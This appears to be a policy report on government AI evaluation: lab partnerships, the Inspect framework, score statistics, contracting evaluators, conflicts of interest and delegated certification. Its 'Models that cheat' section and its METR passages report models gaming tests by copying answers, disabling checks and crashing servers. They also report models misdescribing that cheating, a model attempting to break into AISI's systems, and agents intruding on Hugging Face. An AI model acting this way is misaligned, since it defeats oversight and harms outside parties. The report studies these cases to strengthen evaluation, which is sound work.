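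Closer ties also create security risks. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that every new partner and cloud connection gives spies another way in. An intruder trying only to steal a commercial model might appear to be spying on nuclear systems, which could provoke a much stronger response. The classified weapons networks are separate from the internet, but many research systems around them are not. A laboratory that holds copies of several companies' unreleased models would be an especially attractive target, so testers should probably delete the copies when they finish.

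### Cost, speed and depth

The laboratories' charges cover benefits, buildings, security and administration as well as salaries. Suppose a scientist earns $180,000, benefits add 35%, laboratory overheads add 70% to that total and the Energy Department adds a 3% charge. A year's work would cost about $425,000, 21% more than the $350,000 benchmark for a technical post. Real rates differ between laboratories, and classified work usually costs more.

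The testing centre could limit its costs by buying only part of several experts' time. At the same rate, three weapons scientists working half-time and one full-time engineer would cost about $1.1 million for a year, roughly a tenth of the centre's annual appropriation. Experts lent through the TRAINS taskforce might cost it nothing, but their agencies could recall them for more urgent work.

A first project would probably take six to nine months to produce useful results, including two to four months to arrange the agreement. Hiring from a frontier lab takes about as long. Later projects could start within weeks if the agreement allowed for them. Many scientists at the weapons laboratories already have security clearances.

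In nuclear, chemical and biological subjects, the laboratories can design new tests and judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon. They also have some AI specialists, including those at Oak Ridge's centre for AI security research, but few people who have trained a frontier model. They would therefore need help with elicitation, and could do little to judge a developer's argument that a model will behave safely. The best arrangement is probably for CAISSI to choose the questions, control the budget and supply the elicitation experts, while the laboratories provide the subject knowledge and secure computers.

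## Sharing open-source evaluation software

A weapons scientist at a national laboratory can write good test questions, but a testing body also needs software to put those questions to a model, contain the model's actions and record the results. Britain's AISI made its own software, the Inspect framework, freely available in May 2024. It develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created the framework.

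### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset of test items, a solver that gets the model's answers and a scorer that marks them. The example below tests whether a model can work out when a train arrives.

```python
from inspect_ai.solver import generate
from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai import Task, task

@task
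def train_times():
    return Task(
        dataset=[
            Sample(input="A train leaves at 09:40 and takes 85 minutes. "
                         "When does it arrive?", target="11:05"),
            Sample(input="A train leaves at 22:50 and takes 95 minutes. "
                         "When does it arrive?", target="00:25"),
        ],
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=includes(),
    )
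```

Each sample pairs a question with the correct answer. A real test would load a hundred or more from a file. The solver, `generate()`, sends each question to the model once and collects the reply. The scorer, `includes()`, marks a reply correct if it contains the right time. One command runs the test, and changing the model's name in that command runs it on a different model. The program works with more than 20 model providers and with models on a team's own computers, according to its documentation, AISI's *Inspect*.

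Even in this test, the scorer would wrongly reject "11.05" and accept "either 11:05 or 12:05". Inspect can instead use a language model to compare each reply with the correct answer. This handles differences in wording better, but the grading model also makes mistakes.

To test an agent, the evaluator replaces `generate()` with a solver that lets the model use tools. If the question came with a file of 4,000 train times, the model might write a short program to search it, look at the output, fix an error and try again. Inspect's built-in agent repeats this loop until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, time or cost.

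The model's program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. A faulty or hostile program should then damage only the sandbox. Evaluators can choose a simple container for ordinary tests, a system that manages many containers for complex ones, or virtual machines for the riskiest. They also decide which tools the model gets and whether it can reach the internet.

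Inspect writes a log that includes the model's messages, its use of tools, the results and the score. An evaluator can open the log in a viewer and read how the model reached each answer.

### How much a score can prove

Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 train questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, which is about 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the team drew a different 100 questions of the same kind. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 50% to 70%. A second model that scored 65% might therefore be no better than the first. Halving the width of the interval would take 400 questions.

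Related questions provide less information than independent ones. If the 100 questions came from 20 timetables, five from each, a model that misread one timetable might get all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same timetable, the 100 questions would provide only about as much information as 33 independent ones. The standard error would rise to about 8.5 points, and the interval would widen to between 43% and 77%.

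Running the same test questions again greatly improves the estimate of how well a model does on those questions, but only slightly improves the estimate of how well it would do on all the similar questions that the test could have included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first measure benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

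The table shows how large the difference is in the train example. It assumes that two-thirds of the variation in results comes from some questions being harder than others, and one-third from the model giving inconsistent answers to the same question. A team can estimate that split only by running questions more than once.

| What the team runs | Standard error for the questions used | Standard error for similar questions in general |
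|---|---|---|
| 100 questions once | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 questions five times | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 500 different questions once | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

The last two rows each use 500 answers, so they cost about the same to run. A team that treated five runs of 100 questions as 500 independent results would report a standard error of 2.2 points, but the correct figure for similar questions is 4.2. AISI's Zero Energy test is an extreme case because it runs effectively one question a dozen times.

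Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models. It estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, and often gives narrower intervals. It relies on more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, gives an example of what the method can reveal. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one on simple tables and one on logical arguments. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to give different answers to the same argument question on different runs. Anyone relying on a model for either job would need to know about this difference, which the average score doesn't show.

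### Models that cheat

These calculations assume that a pass means the model did the task, but agents can sometimes pass without doing it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (December 2025), Hamin and Edelman report on their search of old logs from CAISI, the US testing centre. They count a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators built it, even if it breaks no stated rule.

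One test used puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which the aim is to find a hidden string of text. GPT-5 searched the internet for a published solution and copied the string. In a test of fixing old software bugs, OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version of the software that already had the fix. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to fix a bug that was making an internal check fail, but disabled the check instead. A third test, CVE-Bench, asked models to exploit a specific security flaw. CAISI reports that GPT-4o ignored the flaw and sent the server random data until the server stopped responding. The evaluation software worked as designed and recorded a pass in all these cases.

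Successful cheating appeared in about 0.3% of logs on the first two tests and at least 4.8% on CVE-Bench. The CVE-Bench rate is almost as large as the standard error in the train example, and it doesn't shrink when the evaluator runs more tasks. Cheating also distorts comparisons, because a model that sticks to the intended task will score lower than an equally able model that cheats.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones cheat too. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. These figures include failed attempts. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and they believe that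 no undetected cheating has inflated their published scores.

Asking the model about its behavior is not a reliable check. When AISI asked about the attempts afterwards, the models' answers described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend, though it tested only five models, too few to settle the question. CAISI's *Background* cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more. AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

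CAISI's method for detecting cheating uses several language models as reviewers. Each one reads the log alongside the intended solution and rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that something improper happened. People then check the cases with high average ratings. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. AISI's *Transect* (2026) describes a free tool for similar work that the institute released in October 2026. The tool turns a long transcript into an interactive report that links each automated judgement to the passages behind it.

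Preventing cheating involves trade-offs. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre decided to run its coding tests offline but to let models install software and visit approved websites in its hacking tests. Real hackers can use the whole internet, so restricting access may lead a test to underestimate a model, but leaving access unrestricted can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test to make it more realistic, and in August 2026 it reported that some had acted against real people outside the test. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work.

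### Who uses Inspect, and the shared test library

By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, according to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has built its own cloud platform on it. AISI reports that other government institutions also use Inspect but does not name them there. AISI had earlier helped CAISI adopt the sandboxing tools. AISI also lists Petri, Anthropic's framework for testing alignment, among the extensions to Inspect, so at least one frontier lab builds on it.

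Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework in November 2024 after a three-month trial of Inspect. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains that converting tests into a partner's format had been painful, and that evaluators could solve common problems such as sandboxing better together. A common format lets a government rerun another institute's test instead of rebuilding it from a written description.

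Many of the tests are in a companion library, Inspect Evals. It began in 2024 as a handful of examples and had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025). By May 2026 it had more than 120, containing over 200 tasks. AISI is probably counting tasks when it gives a figure of "over 200" evaluations. AISI's catalogue, *Inspect Evals*, includes tests of hacking, hazardous biological knowledge, persuasion and scheming, along with many of coding and general knowledge.

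Maintaining the Inspect Evals library became too much work for a central team. *About the Register* explains that since 8 May 2026 new tests have stayed in their creators' repositories, and the library only lists them. This makes tests easier to share, but the quality checks on outside tests are fairly minimal, so a government should check a test before using it.

### When the test is public

Most of the tests in the library are public, so a model can get the answers in two ways. It may have seen them during training, which evaluators call training-data contamination, and a high score then shows memory more than ability. An agent may also look up the answers during the test, as GPT-5 did. Scale AI, which also evaluates models, found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many public tests.

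Running the test offline prevents the second kind of leak but not the first. To check for memorised answers, a team can write new questions of the same type and difficulty. If the small model scores 60% on the public train questions and 40% on 100 new ones, the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some public tests, such as LiveBench, regularly release new questions for the same reason.

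For important decisions, a government needs tests that developers have never seen. A team can easily run such tests with Inspect by using the public software with a private dataset. NIST's AITE programme likewise keeps its test data in a closed environment. But secrecy doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. CAISI recorded its highest cheating rate, 4.8%, on its own non-public version of CVE-Bench, because models could exploit a weak scorer without knowing the answer.

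Secret tests also become less useful as they are used. If a team runs one on a developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy of the questions unless the access agreement forbids it. A testing body therefore has to keep writing new tests or pay somebody else to write them.

### What a new team still has to supply

A testing body needs other systems besides Inspect, and in June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the ones it runs. The playbook has five parts. "Evaluate" covers the testing framework, and "Isolate" covers how to contain a model according to the risk of the work. "Connect" covers the link to companies' models, including records of who used them and what that use cost. "Run" covers the machines and data that researchers work with, and "Scale" covers how to host the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer. The playbook links to the code that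 AISI has released.

The playbook could save a new institute from months of mistakes, but the institute would still need computers to run the tests. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), from the non-profit that now maintains the library, recommends about 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and most of the tests need only half a gigabyte of memory. A good laptop can therefore run many of them on a company's model over the internet. Hosting a very large model for weeks of research needs more powerful equipment, which a small country might have to rent or borrow from a university.

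Access to models is a harder problem. Anyone with an account can use Inspect to test a commercially available model, but not an unreleased model or one with its safeguards turned off. Two institutes with the same software can therefore reach very different conclusions about a model if only one has this access.

Sharing the software doesn't give evaluators skill in elicitation. Inspect's built-in agent is only a starting point, and a skilled evaluator might get much better performance from the same model.

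Evaluation software also cannot show whether a test measures the right thing. Somebody has to judge whether a model that passes 60% of a set of hacking puzzles would help a real attacker, and how the government should respond. Officials could easily treat a working dashboard of benchmark scores as a substitute for that judgement.

### The risks of a common framework

If everyone uses the same software, they also share its mistakes. One of Inspect's standard scorers uses a language model to judge whether a reply is factually correct, and by default that model is the one being tested. The documentation explains this and shows how to choose a different judge, but a hurried team could still miss it and keep the default.

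Institutes that share evaluation software could also share its weak elicitation. If ten institutes used the default agent and it brought out less than a model could do, all ten would underestimate the model, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Widely published prompts may also help models recognise that they are being tested.

Security flaws are another common weakness. AISI tightened the way Inspect reads files out of a sandbox, according to the program's change log. Before the change, a misleading link inside the sandbox could in some circumstances have led Inspect to read a protected file. Because the software is shared, one fix protects everyone who updates, while a team with its own private framework might never have found the problem.

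The benefits of sharing evaluation software probably outweigh the drawbacks, particularly for small teams, whose own software would have more bugs and fewer people looking for them. For the most important decisions, though, a second team should build its own version of the test with a different agent and scorer. If the two results disagree, one of the teams may well have made a mistake that neither would have found alone.

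Dependence on Britain is a more practical worry. AISI could lose money or political support, and the shared library has already had a funding problem. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, the British organisation that then ran the library, appealed for $50,000. AISI was paying Arcadia £53,000 for three months, enough for 1.2 full-time-equivalent staff, when Arcadia had asked for enough for three. AISI, CAISI and METR all used the library. Users reported that some tests crashed and others failed without warning. Some tests stopped working entirely when other software they relied on changed.

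Individual grant-makers filled the gap. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, commented that a large funder should take over. Arcadia's budget for three full-time staff was £90,000 for the three months, or £360,000 (about $480,000) a year. That is less than the cost of two technical posts at the US benchmark of $350,000 each.

Because the software is open source, other governments could copy it and continue the work if Britain stopped, but they would need engineers who already knew the code. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an international network of testing bodies with ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States. If the members split the cost of four engineers equally, each would pay about $140,000 a year. For that small sum, the other members would have people who understood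 the tools and could take over if Britain stopped.

### Cost, speed and depth

The software is free, so the cost is mainly staff. Two engineers would cost about $700,000 a year at the US benchmark. Inspect would save a new team about $525,000 if the team would otherwise have needed three engineers for six months to build its own framework. That estimate is a guess, but Apollo Research told AISI that Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves".

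A competent programmer could install Inspect and run a public test within a day or two. Even with the playbook, two engineers would probably need three to six months to build a secure system for testing agents, with proper logging and control over internet access. Someone who had learned Inspect on a course such as ARENA would start faster.

Shared software by itself only lets a team run established tests. A team with its own subject experts can also use it to build new tests more quickly, because the experts can concentrate on the task and the scoring. The software does very little to help anyone judge a developer's safety argument, beyond letting them rerun the developer's tests if the developer shares them.

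## Contracting independent evaluators

A government that has free evaluation software but few subject experts can pay outside organisations to write tests, run them or review the results. AISI, the EU AI Office and the US testing centre all work with outside organisations in this way. The government still has to decide what it wants to know, arrange access to the models and judge the work.

### Defining the question

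A request to find out whether a model is dangerous is too vague for a supplier to price sensibly. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, who might cause it, what those people can already do and which obstacle the model would remove. A buyer worried about chemical weapons might ask for an uplift trial with science graduates. A supplier can price that trial once the buyer decides the smallest effect it must detect.

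In its 2025 tender notice (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Act*), the EU AI Office asks contractors to hold workshops with the office and work out scenarios and danger thresholds before they write any tests. This makes sense for an office that is still building its expertise. But a supplier that helps decide which risks matter may also earn money from testing for them, so the office's own staff should make the final decision on which risks to test for.

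AISI seems to keep more control. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, a listing on a procurement website, describes a contract under which suppliers write chemistry and biology questions, prepare marking schemes and find experts whose scores AISI can compare with a model's. AISI gives the suppliers detailed guidance on each item.

### Grants, contracts and research agreements

A grant suits an open research problem, such as how to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. The recipient chooses most of the method, and the funder usually can't insist on a particular test by a set date. AISI's Challenge Fund offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, according to a notice from the science department, DSIT (2025).

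A contract suits a defined product, because the buyer can withhold payment if the work is poor. In July 2025 AISI signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research non-profit, for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous behaviour. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, with 70% of the marks for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value. Under a common scoring formula, a bidder charging twice the lowest price would lose 10 marks, which it could make up by scoring about 14 percentage points higher on quality. This weighting favours good work only if the people marking the bids can recognise it.

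AISI has also paid for help administering outside evaluations. A DSIT award notice (2025) describes a £2.3 million contract with a company called Smarter Society to run a fund for buying these evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. The aim was to "massively increase" the number of tests AISI had.

The EU tender was worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover different risks, and the sixth is for software and computing support for testing agents. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that the AI safety non-profit would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats for three years. It has three subcontractors and two partners: SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks.

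*Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, values that lot at €1.8 million. If the contract uses the full amount, the six organisations will share €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each. That pays for only part of a specialist's time at each one. The AI Office gets better value than this suggests because some of the tests already exist. For example, SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt its Virology Capabilities Test.

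American agencies can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement, in which both sides contribute staff, equipment or data. By law, the agency can accept money from its partner but cannot pay the partner. This saves the government money but gives it little leverage if the partner is slow.

### Access and confidentiality

A supplier needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards turned off. The easiest solution is for the supplier to write the test and government staff to run it under the government's own access agreement. If the supplier's staff have to run it, the developer will want to know who they are and how they protect secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and the government could ask other suppliers for a similar system.

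In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without its owner handing it over. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the test must stay secret. With OpenMined's PySyft software, an evaluator can send a program to the computers that hold the secret material. The owner checks the program, runs it and releases only the results.

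This could make developers more willing to cooperate, but if only the score leaves the developer's computers, the evaluator can't read the logs to check whether the model cheated.

The buyer also has to plan for losing access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. If the promised model doesn't arrive, the contract should therefore give the supplier other useful work, such as testing downloadable models.

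### Checking and owning the work

A government can get new benchmarks through a research agreement, as it did with Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem. According to CDO Magazine, the agreement dates from February 2025 and was first meant to produce tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding. The government later chose chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts assembled 600 questions about processes that could be used for good or harm, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them.

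Scale tested about 30 models. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they usually answered it. Scale kept the questions private.

A buyer should check such a test before accepting it. Government chemists could recheck a random 60 of the 600 questions. If they found three bad ones, the true share of bad questions would probably be between 1% and 14%, and they would need to check more questions before relying on small differences between models. They should also run the test themselves on one or two models to see whether they get the same scores as the supplier.

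The contract should give the government the evaluation's questions, answers, code and complete logs, with the right to change them and share them with other agencies. If the government owns only a report, it will have to pay the supplier again to test each new model. The contract should also bar the supplier from selling the questions to developers.

A supplier can become hard to replace even if it owns nothing. In June 2026 DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue security and programme support inside AISI because, according to its notice, the work needed "immediate continuity" (DSIT, 2026). To avoid this, a buyer can ask for written instructions and a month of joint work with government staff before the contract ends.

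### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. No government commissioned the independent investigation that followed. OpenAI and METR agreed its terms on 29 July, and METR published its report four weeks later.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation in which two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. If all three worked on all six days, their time on site was worth about $27,000 at the $350,000 benchmark for a technical post, excluding time they spent on the report elsewhere. The credits were worth about 15 times that amount. A government that wanted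 to work as quickly would need a computing budget as well as experts.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this sample, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much broader set. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 records, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the records and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

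This was enough to establish how the agents coordinated the attack and what reasons they wrote down. The agreement excluded several questions a regulator would want answered, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they had AI agents analyse most of it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR found errors in the analysis and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. A government could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat the most important parts of the analysis.

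OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it described. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgements during drafting and redaction. This is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator's need for future access can influence a report.

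Redaction was a bigger problem in METR's next major assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, which would cost about $185,000 at the benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some secrecy may be reasonable, but a government that pays for such an assessment should insist on seeing the full version. Without the full version or a legal right to appoint its own experts, it has to trust both the evaluator and the company.

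### How independent the evaluators are

Contracting with independent evaluators can still mean relying on lab alumni. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI for METR and is credited on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. American criminal law on officials' financial conflicts generally doesn't cover a contractor's employees, so the government may have less protection than if it had hired the same person directly.

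Bak-Coleman mainly criticises AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, wrote for its field. Evaluators fill in a checklist on whether they currently work for the company under test or a direct competitor, but it doesn't cover recent jobs or job offers. METR disclosed that one person on the Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but still answered "No" to the employment question. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

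Personal ties to labs can also matter. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the US centre, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff.

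Some evaluators also have financial ties to labs. METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from labs for its assessments, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI has since chosen as an assessor. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, four months after Scale announced its agreement with the US centre. If Meta still holds the stake, an outside party should check any Scale test that ranks Meta's models against those of its competitors.

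The companies also choose most of their assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Outside evaluators want that access partly because they think tests of finished models are too shallow. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator.

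AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former lab staff are well suited to the work. That is a good reason not to ban all ties to labs, but a buyer can screen much more carefully than AEF-1 does. It can ask each named evaluator about their own and their spouse's jobs, consulting, investments and discussions about future jobs over the past four years, and require updates during the project. It should also ask the supplier about its funders and investors.

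*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a useful test from METR's policy, in which staff imagine publishing every detail of a conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. The buyer should apply this test itself, since the evaluator has a reason to judge its own conflicts leniently. American heart associations offer a good model by letting people with useful knowledge and a real conflict join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the conflict affects.

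Governments can also hire from outside the AI safety field. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the EU work on risks to society. A government could pair a consultancy or university that has few lab ties with a specialist evaluator that has more. The specialist would explain the technical evidence, and the other supplier would check the conclusions.

### A clearinghouse to assign evaluators

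The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors who met minimum standards. Developers who opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would assign an auditor to each audit. In principle, an auditor could then criticise a developer without losing the next job. The memo recommends this over relying on an independent agency because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to keep such agencies independent.

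The best evidence for separating payment from selection comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not have this effect. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than a judgement that an AI model is safe.

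Voluntary participation is probably the weakest part of the American proposal, because the developers with the most to hide can stay out. The government could respond by buying AI only from companies that take part, but a developer that didn't need government customers could still refuse. Neutral assignment also does little about access, since a developer that can't choose its auditor can still give the auditor incomplete data or restrict the questions.

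Another objection is that there are too few evaluators for the clearinghouse to choose from. If only three organisations can assess a hacking test and two have ties to the developer, the clearinghouse must assign the third. Steady fees might attract new firms, but this would take years. Accreditation would also be difficult while the field has no agreed standard for a pass. A president who disliked an evaluator's findings might also pressure a federal clearinghouse to remove that evaluator from its list.

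Companies whose business depends on choosing their own examiners may fight having independent evaluators assigned to them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign the agencies instead. The final law required only a study, and regulators never set up the board.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. This would be quicker because it needs no legislation, but it would give the industry more influence over who gets paid. A government can already get most of the clearinghouse's benefit for its own evaluations by choosing and paying the supplier itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's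 national accreditation service certify firms, which could give buyers a list to choose from. The clearinghouse would help most where developers hire their own verifiers, as they would under some licensing schemes.

### Why the buyer needs its own experts

In its Deepwater programme, the US Coast Guard handed too much technical judgement to a supplier. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to modernise its ships and aircraft. The joint venture also managed the programme, so it had a large say in what the Coast Guard bought and in judging whether the work was good enough.

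One early project lengthened old patrol boats from 110 feet to 123. The hulls buckled, and in late 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats after spending nearly $100 million on them. The government later sued the shipyard, alleging that it had overstated the strength of the hulls, and the shipyard settled for $8.5 million. Coast Guard engineers had also warned about the structure of a larger ship in the programme, but they could only advise. The Coast Guard took over management of the programme in 2007 but had trouble hiring enough people.

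An AI testing body could make the same mistake by letting one supplier choose the risks, write the tests, run them and declare the results reliable. To avoid this, it needs at least a subject expert, an engineer who can rerun the tests and a statistician, all with the authority to reject bad work. They would cost about $1.05 million a year at the benchmark, which is a lot for a single small contract but reasonable for a programme the size of the EU's.

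Agencies with in-house experts can also hire outside evaluators to review their work. AISI paid SaferAI £63,542.92 in October 2025 to review its methods of assessing risk, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). That is less than a quarter of the benchmark annual cost of a technical post.

### Cost, speed and depth

A small contract can start quickly if the government already has a list of approved suppliers. AISI stopped taking bids for its evaluation fund on 9 October 2024 and awarded the contract on the 21st. In December 2025 it awarded a £348,959 contract for methods of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure, and the work began 17 days later, according to a DSIT notice (2026). Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* names the supplier as RAND Europe, a research institute. The EU tender was much slower. Bids closed on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million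 Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and FAR.AI announced its selection more than five months later.

| Arrangement | Cost to the government | Time to first useful work | Hardest task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small contract from an approved list | About £60,000 to £350,000 | Two to six months | Reviewing methods or developing part of a test |
| Large open tender | €9.08 million for the EU's six lots | Nine months to a year | Designing new tests |
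| Research agreement | Mainly staff time | 20 months for DualChem | Designing new tests |
| Rapid investigation like METR's | About $400,000 in computing, plus staff | Four weeks, once the developer agrees | Judging evidence from inside a lab |

The times in the table are partly guesses, because testing still has to be completed after a contract is signed. Contracting is usually faster than training officials, and a good evaluator can match a lateral hire's depth of expertise. A government could get evaluations as quickly as METR's investigation when it needs them by signing contracts with several evaluators in advance, checking them for conflicts of interest each year and reserving money for computing.

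## Delegated certification and self-assessment in aviation and medical devices

Under delegated certification, the regulated company, or a body that the company pays, certifies that the product meets the rules. The regulator hands over both the evaluation and the decision about what the results mean, whereas a government that contracts an independent evaluator keeps that decision.

Regulators delegate mainly because they are short of staff and the people who best understand a new product usually work for its manufacturer. In the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to make safety findings for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Replacing them one for one with government staff would cost $525 million a year at the $350,000 benchmark for a technical post, although many of them presumably did this work alongside other engineering.

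### How Boeing employees acted for the regulator

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, and each dealt directly with an FAA contact. Under a newer system, fully in place by 2009, the FAA authorises the company, and an experienced company such as Boeing chooses and manages its own representatives. The company was meant to handle routine items while the FAA examined anything new or critical.

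The representatives had a duty to put the FAA's interests first, but Boeing paid and supervised them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought the new system had removed that check.

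The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

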